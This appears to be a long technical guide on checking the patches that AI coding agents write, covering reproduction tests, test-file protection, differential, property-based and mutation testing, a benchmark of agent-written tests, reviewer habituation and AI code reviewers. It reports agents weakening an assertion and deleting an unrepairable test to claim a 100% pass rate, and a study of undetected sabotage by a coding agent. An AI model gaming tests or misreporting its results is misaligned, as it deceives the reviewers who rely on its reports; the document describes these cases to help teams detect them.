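A reviewer can check a reproduction test by copying the new test files, without the rest of the patch, onto the old code and running them there. A test that passes on the old code can't have detected the bug. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a date routine that mishandles regional formats, where the agent's test asserts only that the output is a string.

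Xu and Wu replayed 2,548 passing checks that GPT-5.6-sol had run while working on 110 bugs, and found that 46% did not distinguish the patched code from the faulty code. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch with no better evidence than such checks. Replaying the checks took a median of 11 seconds per run.

Telling the agent the result of each replay cut that share to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% when it received only a general reminder to consider its evidence. The agent fixed about as many bugs either way, so the feedback mainly helps whoever judges the patch.

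The test must also fail on the old code because of the bug. If it imports a function that only the patch defines, it will fail there with an import error whether or not the bug exists. A test can also be so narrow that it rejects correct fixes. Of the checks that failed on the old code and passed on the agent's patch, 26.9% failed on the developers' own fix. If a team keeps such a test, it may later block a correct change.

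### Confirming that the tests ran

The next check compares the tests that ran with the tests requested, to catch runs that end before reaching the relevant test. It counts a missing, skipped or crashed test as unknown, never as a pass. In one of Gao's cases, an agent working on pytest accidentally deleted the return value of a function that pytest uses while starting up, so none of the requested tests ran. With the return value restored, the tests ran, and the one for the original bug failed.

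A *coverage* tool records which lines a test run executes, so it can confirm that the run reached the changed lines. A test can reach the right component without running those lines. Gao describes a script that imported the real Django and entered its database layer, but a mock supplied the query's result, so the code that should have built the query never ran. For an important test, it is worth tracing which line produced the event that the assertion checks.

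### Running the whole suite

Running the project's full test suite shows whether the patch broke any behaviour that already has a test. Running it on the unpatched code too shows which failures the patch didn't cause.

In another pytest task, two models made the same change to the code that retrieves recorded warnings. The patch passed both requested tests, but the changed code matched only the exact type of warning requested, so a user who asked for any warning no longer received a `UserWarning`. Running the full test suite would have revealed the error, because an existing test fails on this patch.

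### Protecting the test files

Passing tests are weak evidence that a patch is correct if the agent has changed the tests. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that replaced the assertion "equals 5" with "is truthy", which almost any value satisfies. In another suite, it removed a test it couldn't repair and reported a 100% pass rate. The study recommends that a person validate any change to an assertion or to the set of tests that run.

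A complete ban on editing tests would be too strict, because some tasks change the required behaviour and make old tests wrong. The automated checks can separate the two cases:

1. Run the existing tests from the main code, ignoring the patch's edits to them, on the patched program. A failure means either that the patch broke something or that the task made the test obsolete.
2. Run the patch's versions of the same tests. If a test failed in the previous run and passes now, the agent's edit made it pass, and a person should read that edit.
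3. Compare the number of tests run and skipped with the number before the patch.

The same protection should cover sample data, the test runner's settings and the scripts that start the checks, since an edit to any of these can disable a test without changing the test file. Reviewers should also check for new mocks. In a study cited by Xu and Wu, Hora and Robbes found that agents' commits use mocks more heavily than other commits.

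### Tests from a different author

Tests that the agent hasn't seen catch patches fitted to the visible tests. They can also catch a misreading of the task if someone other than the agent wrote them. By default, only the agent writes new tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a test file in 83.6% of the tasks examined in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026).

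An agent that misreads a task can repeat the mistake in its tests. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds that asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because it can overlook the same thing each time.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes, using faulty programs from five models. When a model wrote tests in the same conversation as its faulty code, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. Tests written from the task description in a new conversation detected 25%. Once the code was visible, adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points, so the models were apparently taking the expected answers from the faulty code. Step-by-step reasoning didn't remove the effect. The tests written in the same conversation covered over 95% of the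 lines on average, so high coverage doesn't guarantee that tests will detect faults. The models were small and the tasks short, so the exact rates won't carry over to large codebases.

ExecCritic uses one agent to write the test and another to repair the code. The test agent sees the issue and the old code but not the patch. The system accepts the test only if it fails cleanly on the old code, then freezes it so that the repair agent can revise the program but not the test. In one Django task, the first patch skipped a type check whenever a list was empty. The frozen test checked for an error in that case and failed, so the repair agent corrected the patch.

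A separate test agent can raise or lower a coding agent's success rate, depending on which model writes the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters solved 61.2% of the tasks without a test agent, 57.3% with tests from an identical Qwen model, and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6-sol. After Tao and colleagues trained both Qwen agents for their roles, the pair solved 72.6%, though they used more computation than the original agent.

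Two agents can still misread an unclear issue in the same way, so a person should check the tests' expected results against the task. This takes much less time than writing the tests. The team should also withhold some tests from the agent because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a test is no longer unseen evidence once the agent has used its result to revise the patch.

### Comparing old and new behaviour

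*Differential testing* runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares what they do. It catches unrequested changes without anyone having to supply expected answers, because the old version provides them. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) counts a difference when only one version raises an error, the versions raise different types of error, or both finish with different outputs. The tool ignores incidental details such as timestamps and discards any test whose result changes when it runs again.

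Writing a test that runs the changed code can be difficult. In one example, the patch changes an internal function that users can't call directly. DiffTestGen traces the function's callers back to a public function, `validate`, then prompts a model for tests that call it. If some changed lines still haven't run, it reports them to the model and requests more tests. DiffTestGen found a difference in behaviour in 78.2% of 463 pull requests.

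Most of those differences were presumably intended, since a patch is supposed to change something. *DeepDiff* (2026) addresses the same problem in security patches. Comparing the versions on harmless inputs reveals differences but can't separate regressions from deliberate changes, so the system adds a language model to tell them apart.

Meta generates tests when an engineer submits a diff, looking for ones that pass on the old version and fail on the new. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) covers 22,126 generated tests and reports that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) describes one source of false alarms. A test generated from faulty code can record the fault as the expected result and then fail when a patch fixes it.

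### General rules and generated inputs

*Property-based testing* checks a general rule on many generated inputs, and so catches cases that nobody thought to write down. For the door panel, the rule is that the light is never green while any door is open. Random door settings would almost never expose the patch that ignores door 2, which fails only when door 2 is the sole open door. A better generator opens one door at a time:

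```
for door in 1 to 32:
    shut all the doors, then open this one
    assert the light is not green
```

This takes 32 inputs, and the one for door 2 fails.

Almost any program should avoid crashes and memory errors. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, a tool that checks only for these failures. It rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches from older repair systems.

A patch can satisfy a rule and still be wrong. Gao examined agent-written code that decides which of two items in an XML document comes first. The code sorted the visible example correctly, but it contained a counter that changed with every call, so it could report both that A comes before B and that B comes before A, which crashed a sort. Two rules would catch this fault: opposite comparisons can't both be true, and repeating a comparison must give the same answer. With the counter removed, the code satisfied both rules on the tested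 cases, but after items had moved within the document, it was right in only 8 of 28 cases.

### Planting faults to check the tests

*Mutation testing* checks a test suite by making a small change to the program, such as turning `<` into `>`, and running the suite on the changed program, called a *mutant*. The suite *kills* the mutant if any test gives a different result than it did on the original. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed, excluding *equivalent mutants*, which behave the same as the original. If a mutant that isn't equivalent survives, it reveals behaviour that no test checks.

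*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends mutation testing, which plants faults in the code to check whether the tests catch them, when one agent writes both the code and the tests. It suggests having an agent choose where to plant the faults. Each experiment needs its own copy of the code, or the planted faults interfere with each other. Someone may also have to decide whether a mutant that passes the tests is equivalent, meaning that it behaves the same as the original code.

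A high mutation score is weak evidence that a test suite will detect faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) tried suites of model-written tests on 6,066 hard-to-find faults in model-written code. Suites selected for their mutation score made the program give a wrong output for 32.2% of the faults, and suites selected for line coverage did so for 32.9%. Both kinds detected only 1 to 2% of the faults, because the tests' expected results were wrong.

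When models instead wrote the expected results from the task description, without seeing the code, detection rose by around 6.6 points on average. Hamidi and colleagues kept only the hardest fault for each task, so ordinary faults should be easier to detect. But planting faults can't show whether an expected result is right. The many extra test runs are also probably worthwhile only for a small amount of critical code.

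### The flush patch under each check

The incorrect flush patch from Gao's study makes every write flush the stream, leaves explicit calls to `flush()` ineffective, and crashes on output objects without a flush function.

| Check | Result for the wrong patch |
| --- | --- |
| New test on the old code | Finds nothing. The test fails before the patch and passes after it, as it does for the correct repair. |
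| Did the test reach its target? | The test ran, but a trace shows that both recorded flushes came from `write()` and none from the explicit `flush()`. |
| Whole suite | Finds nothing in the official tests that Gao ran. |
| Edits to tests | Finds nothing, since the agent left the tests alone. |
| Tests from another author | Exposes the ineffective `flush()` if the test clears the mock's record just before the call, and the crash if it uses an output object without a flush function. |
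| Old and new behaviour compared | Exposes the crash but misses the ineffective `flush()`, because the explicit call does nothing in either version. |
| General rule | "Every call to `flush()` flushes the stream before it returns" fails as soon as the generator tries a call. Varying the output object exposes the crash. |
| Planted faults | Probably finds nothing. Deleting the patch's one new line makes the test fail, so the test looks sound. |

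Comparing old and new behaviour can't reveal a bug that both versions share, so it complements a reproduction test but can't replace one.

An easy variation on planting faults is to delete the `flush()` line from the test instead of changing the program. This does expose the weak test, which still passes without the line when a sound test would fail.

### SWEPatchTest: can agents write tests that tell patches apart?

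Teams will want agents to write many of these extra tests. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well such tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. It uses 619 tasks in ten programming languages, taken from three existing benchmarks. For each task, an agent writes a test suite for the issue. The benchmark then runs the suite on the faulty code, the developers' fix and a pool of patches that various agents wrote for the same issue. The pools contain 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 wrong ones, or about 45 and 89 per task.

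A suite has to reproduce the bug, accept the correct patches and reject the wrong ones:

```
reproduction:  g = 1 if the suite fails on the faulty code
                   and passes on the developers' fix, otherwise 0
acceptance:    c = correct patches that pass / all correct patches
rejection:     w = wrong patches that fail / all wrong patches

joint validation rate = (tasks where g = 1, c = 1 and w = 1) / 619
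```

The acceptance and rejection columns below are averages of *c* and *w* over all tasks.

| Model that wrote the tests | Reproduced the bug | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Met all three requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29% | 50.20% | 88.57% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 62.19% | 83.74% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 66.76% | 85.91% | 7.11% |
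| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 40.64% | 80.24% | 5.98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not given | 76.47% | 74.12% | 5.49% |

The best result, 9.21%, amounts to 57 tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's lead over the two Claude models closest to it isn't statistically significant.

The joint rate is low partly because a suite fails the whole task if it misjudges even one patch. A suite with a 99% chance of judging each patch correctly would judge all 133 correctly only about a quarter of the time, if its mistakes were independent. The acceptance and rejection rates are more useful to a team with a single patch to judge. They show that the suites often reject correct patches. Checking a test only against the faulty code and the developers' fix would not reveal this problem.

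For example, the web server Caddy failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests cover. It also required an error when the setting was empty, an error that the official tests don't require. It accepted 49.1% of the correct patches and rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so arguably neither set of tests is clearly right.

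Testing through the program's public functions avoids some false rejections. In a task from the Redis database, two correct patches fix a number's formatting in different files. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value can accept both, while a test that requires a particular helper function would reject at least one of them.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose agents have written 100 patches, of which 70 are correct, and each goes through a generated suite with the average rates above.

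```
                   correct patches that pass    wrong patches that pass
GPT-5.6-sol        70 x 0.5020 = 35.1           30 x (1 - 0.8857) = 3.4
Claude Opus 4.8    70 x 0.7647 = 53.5           30 x (1 - 0.7412) = 7.8
```

The numbers of wrong patches are upper limits because the benchmark counts a run without a usable result as neither an acceptance nor a rejection. Before the test, 70% of the patches were correct. Among those that pass GPT-5.6-sol's suites, at least 35.1 of every 38.5 are correct, or about 91%. With Opus 4.8's suites, the share is about 87%.

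The value of a pass also depends on how good the patches were to begin with:

| Correct before the test | Correct among those that pass, GPT-5.6-sol | Correct among those that pass, Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 75% | 66% |
| 70% | 91% | 87% |
| 90% | 98% | 96% |

A team can run a private trial on closed issues to estimate how often the agent's patches are correct before considering test results. If the agent is usually wrong on a certain kind of task, there is still a lot of doubt about whether a patch for that kind of task is correct, even if it passes the tests.

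Failures are much less informative, especially with the stricter suites. Of the 100 patches, about 61 don't pass GPT-5.6-sol's suites, and 35 of those are correct. About 39 don't pass Opus 4.8's, of which 16 or 17 are correct. Using GPT-5.6-sol's suites would mean investigating about 23 more patches to stop about four more wrong ones, or roughly five investigations for each. The extra work is worth doing for a payment system but probably not for an internal report.

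Several features of the benchmark limit how far these numbers apply elsewhere. Lu and colleagues removed the tasks whose bugs their panel of test-writing agents consistently reproduced, so ordinary issues should be easier. The rates are also averages over tasks, so a suite for one issue may be far better or worse. GPT-5.6-sol's suites accepted 79.19% of correct patches on tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual but only 34.26% on those from DeepSWE.

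"Correct" here means that a patch passes the official tests. Lu and colleagues screened out tasks with visibly weak official tests, but some patches that seem wrongly rejected may still have real faults that those tests miss. In practice, a generated test may also reject a smaller share of wrong patches than the 88.57% or 74.12% measured here, because the wrong patches in the study presumably include many that a project's existing tests would catch. A team that has already run its full suite is left with the less obvious ones.

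Requiring a patch to pass test suites from both models would let fewer wrong patches through. If the two models' mistakes were independent, about 97% of the patches that passed both suites would be correct, but only 27 of the 70 correct patches would pass both. The models' mistakes probably overlap, so the real gain would be smaller. When correct patches fail generated tests this often, it is better to have someone compare the failed test's assertion with the task than to reject the patch automatically.

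## Reading the change and sending comments back

Every check described so far depends on someone having decided what the program should do. A person reading the patch can notice that this decision was wrong or missing.

### What a reader can notice

A patch can pass every test and still solve the wrong problem. Someone who knows how people use OpenRefine would ask what the TSV fix does to CSV files. Reviewers often find that agents' work lacks this kind of knowledge. In the survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 158 described AI-written pull requests as harder to approve than human ones. The most common reason, mentioned by 40.5% of those 158, was missing project context, such as business rules or constraints that nobody had written down.

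A reader can also judge whether code fits the design. In the FrontierCode task about warnings, the output was correct, but the maintainer objected that the code didn't fit the design. A patch can also create a security fault by removing code, as GenProg's patch to libtiff did, and a reader who sees that a safety check has been removed can ask what it was for.

Maintainability is probably the hardest of these to test. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, followed 3.52 million code changes at a large company for a year. Compared with human-written C++, the AI-generated code had more problems with interfaces and with components that depend too closely on each other. It also copied data more than necessary, and the study links such inefficiencies to a 5–8% increase in computing resource use. According to LeadDev's account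 of the study, AI-generated changes drew 1.39 times as many review comments as human ones and 1.92 times as many comment threads that blocked the merge.

Older research on human-written code had similar findings. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found that most problems fixed in review affect how easily people can change the code later rather than what it does now. Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study found that the main difficulty reviewers report is understanding the change.

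### Reading time, complexity and labels

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision to a piece of code. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Telling them that an AI or a person had suggested the revision had no statistically supported effect.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether people read code differently when it is labelled as AI-generated. They took Python code from before October 2021, when people still wrote all of it, and labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. An eye tracker recorded 32 practitioners as they each reviewed four short files. The participants looked at labelled passages for longer, and on one 25-line passage the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But their eye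 movements, which get shorter when people read line by line, did not change in length. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings don't support this.

The extra time may still have helped people find faults. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues, in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. However, those people may have looked longer because they had already spotted a fault. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but did not score whether anyone found them.

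Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* reports an experiment with 107 developers, in which developers missed planted harmful code in 83 of 88 unmonitored sessions. Deliberately harmful code may be harder to spot than an ordinary bug, however.

A label on machine-generated code is still worth having as a record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise such code without help. It also points out that a label does not verify the code, so a team should measure how labels affect what reviewers do rather than how many changes are labelled.

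### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Laboratory sessions last about an hour, so they can't show what happens to someone who reviews agents' work every week. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Habituation at the Gate*, using AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests to projects on GitHub. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, which gave them 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

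| Measure | Earlier | Later | Reviews compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approve | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second half |
| Median time from opening the pull request to the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
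| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenth |

Over half of reviewers (52%) became more approving, while 28% became less so. Comments on particular lines fell by 22%. The longer wait includes the time a pull request spent in the queue, so it is not evidence that reviewers read more slowly.

Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' work and 37.8% for people's. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall.

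### Habituation or better agents

Yu and colleagues favour *habituation* as the explanation, in which people who have approved many harmless changes stop looking closely at the next one. This would resemble the fatigue that Claude Code users seem to develop with permission prompts. The main rival explanation is that the agents improved. The study cannot rule this out, because all four agents in the per-agent analysis received updates during 2025 and it has no direct measure of the quality of their code.

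The comparison with human pull requests doesn't show whether reviewers put in less effort or the agents improved, because better agents would also raise approval of agent pull requests alone. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced effort, but better agents would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer has less to say about a good patch.

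The approval rate is ambiguous because it counts reviews rather than pull requests. On GitHub, a review can approve, request changes or only comment. A rate of 30.1% means one approval for every 3.3 reviews, and 36.8% means one for every 2.7. An agent that needed fewer rounds of comments to reach an acceptable patch would produce that shift even if reviewers' standards stayed the same.

The best evidence for habituation comes from predicting approval separately for each reviewer, using the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. The number of reviews mattered and the date hardly did. If approval rose because agents improved, the date should have mattered. However, the two rise together for any one person, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so their effects are hard to separate. Experience could also raise approval for a good reason. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues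 (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the same dataset and found that people who take part in reviewing agents' pull requests are often steering the agent, not evaluating its work independently. Someone who has steered an agent 30 times has presumably learned which tasks to give it and how to describe them.

Later bugs would be better evidence than approvals. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the merged pull requests that had introduced the bugs. Agents' and people's pull requests differed significantly in only one quarter. This is some reason to doubt that inattentive reviewers were letting through large numbers of agents' bugs, but the study didn't follow the same reviewers over time.

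Both explanations are probably partly right. Yu and colleagues seem mistaken in arguing that the practical outcome is the same either way. If agents improved, lighter reading does little harm, but if reviewers stopped looking, an approval in July was weaker evidence that a patch was correct than one in January. A team can find out which applies to its own reviewers by planting faults, as described below.

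### More code, about as many comments

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses data that end a year later, in June 2026. The data cover open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, and the baseline is the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common.

For most pull requests, the share that a second person reviewed did not fall. It stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI use and was typically about eight points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. The share did fall for 42 accounts that use automation to submit at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% at the low point in the recent data.

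Comments per line of code fell much further. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many as in early 2024 on AI-assisted pull requests, and 46% as many on the others. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. Multiplying the two suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times the code. This is a rough estimate, since the two figures don't cover exactly the same pull requests. AI reviewers may also have taken over some of the minor comments. Still, reviewers seem to be spreading a fixed amount of attention over more code rather than losing interest.

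### What reviewers say they want

Rahman and colleagues asked each respondent the same questions about pull requests from agents and from people, and reviewers said they were stricter with agents.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would block approval if part of the change stayed uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
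| Would stop reviewing if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Want a summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Want a statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

The last row is the most useful for designing a process. Respondents were no more likely to want a named maintenance owner for AI-written changes (12.6%) than for human-written ones (13.8%). They wanted someone to say they understood the change, and a name on a form doesn't show that.

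These answers are hard to reconcile with the finding that GitHub reviewers approve agents' work more often than people's. The surveys and the repository data cover different people, and the questionnaire always asked about human-written changes first, which encourages respondents to contrast agent-written changes with them. But the eye-tracking participants also overestimated how thoroughly they read. Reviewers' accounts of their own standards are useful for deciding what to show them, but are a poor measure of how they actually review.

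### Asking people to explain the change

An approval doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the change. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly at the companies developing the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of up to about 90 minutes. The contributors would have to explain the design, what the code does and how it fails. They could use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers. At least one person would have to answer adequately on each important aspect. After a failed audit, the company would pause releases that depend on the work until somebody understood it.

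Auditing a sample is enough to detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same confidence takes 90 audits, so auditors would need other clues about where to look. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that there is a lack of real-world experience with the scheme and that the grading rules are immature. Contributors might also cram for an audit, so they are given short notice.

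An ordinary software team could try a much smaller version. Once a month, it could pick one merged agent patch at random and ask whoever approved it to spend 15 minutes explaining what it changed, what would break if someone reverted it, and which input worries them most. If nobody can answer, reviewers may also be approving other patches without understanding them.

### A procedure for reading patches

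The steps below follow from these findings, though nobody seems to have tested them as a package.

1. Limit the size of a patch. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that apparent differences in quality between agents' merged fixes were largely explained by the size of the pull request. The studies here don't give a cut-off, so a team might begin with what one person can read carefully in half an hour. When an agent splits a large change, somebody should read the last part against the whole requirement, because features that work separately can fail together.
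2. Put mechanical edits, such as renaming and reformatting, in their own pull request. A reviewer can check most of these by running the same tool again and comparing the results, which leaves more attention for the lines where the agent made a decision.
3. Show the requirement, the evidence and the riskiest lines first, before the full diff.
4. Name an owner who states that they can explain and maintain the change. This can be the person who gave the agent the task, but then someone else should review it.
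5. Rotate reviewers among people who know the component, and have a second person look again at some patches from any long run of approvals. Yu and colleagues recommend both measures.
6. Plant known faults and record how many the reviewers find.

For the door patch that stopped checking door 2, the third step might produce this:

| Shown first | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Requirement | The light is never green while any door is open. |
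| Evidence | With only door 32 open, the new test fails on the old code and passes on the new. Both older tests pass. |
| Lines to read first | The start and the end of the loop, both changed. |
| Not checked | Any case in which a different door is the only one open. |
| Owner | The engineer who assigned the task. |

A reviewer who sees this would probably ask why the start of the loop changed when the guard complained about the last door. The "not checked" row nearly reveals the fault. An agent that has overlooked door 2 may not write that row accurately, so it is better to build the row from the list of test inputs.

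How much else to show is an open question. In the eye-tracking study, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt printed with the labelled code, some as a requirement to check the code against and others as documentation. A full record of the agent's session contains more information but takes much longer to read. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a planned experiment that compares four versions: the diff alone, the diff with the prompt, the diff with a short rationale, and the diff with the whole session. The experiment will measure defects found, false alarms, correct decisions and time spent. These are also the right measures for a team changing its own review screen.

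### Planting known faults

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of how agents repair rule violations, has a design that teams can adapt. It used 30 pull requests, 25 with planted defects and 5 without, on copies of ten open-source projects. One type of defect was a renamed function whose callers still used the old name. For each defect, the researchers wrote an automated check in advance and confirmed that it found the defect in the changed code but not in the original, which settles any later argument about whether the defect was real.

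The faults should be ones that the automated checks miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on how people oversee a coding agent, distinguishes "blatant" defects, which the visible checks expose, from "silent" ones, which they miss. A blatant defect mainly tests whether the reviewer looked at the results page. Wrong patches from the team's own trial of agents on closed issues make good silent defects, because they passed the tests and a real agent made the mistakes.

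Reviewers should know that the team plants faults, but not when. The merge system must block pull requests with planted faults whatever the reviewer decides, and the reviewer should learn the answer right after deciding. Some patches without a planted fault should go through the same process, or a reviewer who objects to everything will get a perfect score.

The samples will be small, so the results are better for assessing a team than an individual. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, the true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. Over a year, the results can still show whether reviewers catch fewer faults as they gain experience with an agent. A falling catch rate on equally difficult faults would be evidence of habituation, since improvements in the agent couldn't explain the fall.

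### How comments go back to the agent

In a typical setup, a reviewer comments on a line and the agent receives the comment with the surrounding code. The agent edits the patch, runs the tests, adds a new version to the pull request and replies in the thread. The reviewer then reads the changes made since their last review.

A useful comment gives the agent something it can check. For the door patch, "this loop looks wrong" leaves the agent to guess what the fault is. A better comment would say that the light goes green when only door 2 is open, that it must not go green when any single door is open, and that the new test should try all 32 doors. This gives the agent a failing input and the rule the patch breaks, and leaves the choice of repair to the agent. If the reviewer mentioned only door 2, the agent might add a special case for that door.

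Agents' patches seem to need slightly more discussion than people's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, a study of 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*).

Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, analysed 33,596 agent pull requests and found that the number of revisions did little to predict whether a pull request was merged, after accounting for reviewers' involvement. Pull requests with at least one review were much more likely to be merged, perhaps because reviewers spend time on patches that already look promising. Large patches were less likely to be merged, as were those force-pushed during review. A *force push* overwrites the earlier versions, so the reviewer can't easily see what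 is new.

Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 of the conversations, half of them from merged pull requests. In 32 cases, the reviewer gave concrete feedback and the agent responded with targeted revisions, and 30 of those merged. None of the other 28 did. Ten had stalled over a disagreement about design and seven were incomplete solutions. The contrast means less than it seems to, because a conversation that moves steadily towards acceptance will almost by definition end in a merge. The failures are more informative, since further comments rarely settled a disagreement about design, which suggests returning to the task or the plan instead. A sensible rule is to stop after two rounds without progress on the same point, then rewrite the task or have a person make the change.

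Each revision can also break something that worked. Imbue (2026) tested what happens when an AI reviewer comments on a patch and another model acts on the comments. In one task, the comments led to a repair that took the patch from passing 22 of 23 tests to passing all of them. In other cases, which Imbue describes as rare, the revision damaged correct code. All checks, including the hidden tests, should therefore run again after every round, and a new version should cancel earlier approvals. Somebody should also read the complete diff before the final approval, since a reviewer who has seen only the latest changes may never have read the whole patch.

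When reviewers keep making the same comment, turning it into a rule takes less work than repeating it. Tran and colleagues gave a model feedback on the kinds of problem their analysis had found most important, and the warnings targeted by that feedback fell by 11.1%. This gain is modest, so automatic checks are better for anything a tool can detect, as they are for the important rules in a standing instruction file.

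## Using AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a language model, or several working together, that reads a pull request and comments on it as a colleague would. Unlike a test, it doesn't need expected results written in advance, and it can read every patch in full, which people no longer can. How far a team can rely on it depends on how many of its comments are right and how many faults it misses.

### How an AI review runs

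Anthropic documents the process for its Code Review product:

1. A review starts when someone opens the pull request, each time the patch changes, or on request.
2. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel. Each looks for a different kind of problem, such as logic errors or security holes.
3. A verification step checks every suspected fault against what the code actually does, and drops the ones that don't hold up.
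4. The system merges duplicates and ranks the rest. "Important" marks a bug to fix before merging, "nit" a minor point, and "pre-existing" a bug that was there before the patch.
5. Each remaining finding becomes a comment on the line concerned.

For the door patch, one agent might report that the patch moved the start of the loop as well as the end, so the panel may now ignore door 2. The verification step runs the function with only door 2 open, and the function returns a green light, which confirms the finding. Another agent might warn of a crash when the list has fewer than 32 values. If the code that calls the function always supplies 32, the system drops the warning.

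The reviewing agents start from the patch, without the conversation in which the coding agent wrote it. This probably helps, since Konstantinou and colleagues found that models caught more of their own faults when they wrote tests in a new conversation.

A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. By default, it looks for bugs that would cause trouble in production and ignores formatting and missing tests. It never approves or blocks a merge, though a team can write its own rule to block merges with important findings.

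### Why a reviewer that finds more can be ignored

*Precision* is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real faults. *Recall* is the share of real faults that the reviewer finds. Suppose 100 pull requests contain 20 real faults, and a developer needs five minutes to check each comment.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments | 16 | 160 |
| Real faults among them | 12 | 16 |
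| Precision | 75% | 10% |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| Time to check every comment | 1 hour 20 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |

B finds four more faults than A, but each additional fault takes three extra hours. That might be acceptable for a payment system, but only if somebody checks all 160 comments. A developer who has found nine out of ten comments wrong will start skipping them. If the team reads fewer than three-quarters of B's comments, it catches fewer faults than it would with A.

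Checking possible flaws in code can take far longer than finding them. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions a search by the company Forescout for security holes in networking software. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and produced 312 candidates. Researchers then spent about 80 hours checking them and confirmed 99.

Vendors have mostly favored precision over recall. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), OpenAI says it accepted somewhat lower recall in its Codex reviewer to reduce false alarms, because developers ignore or switch off a noisy tool. GitHub follows the principle that "silence is better than noise", and its reviewer leaves no comments in 29% of reviews, according to *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

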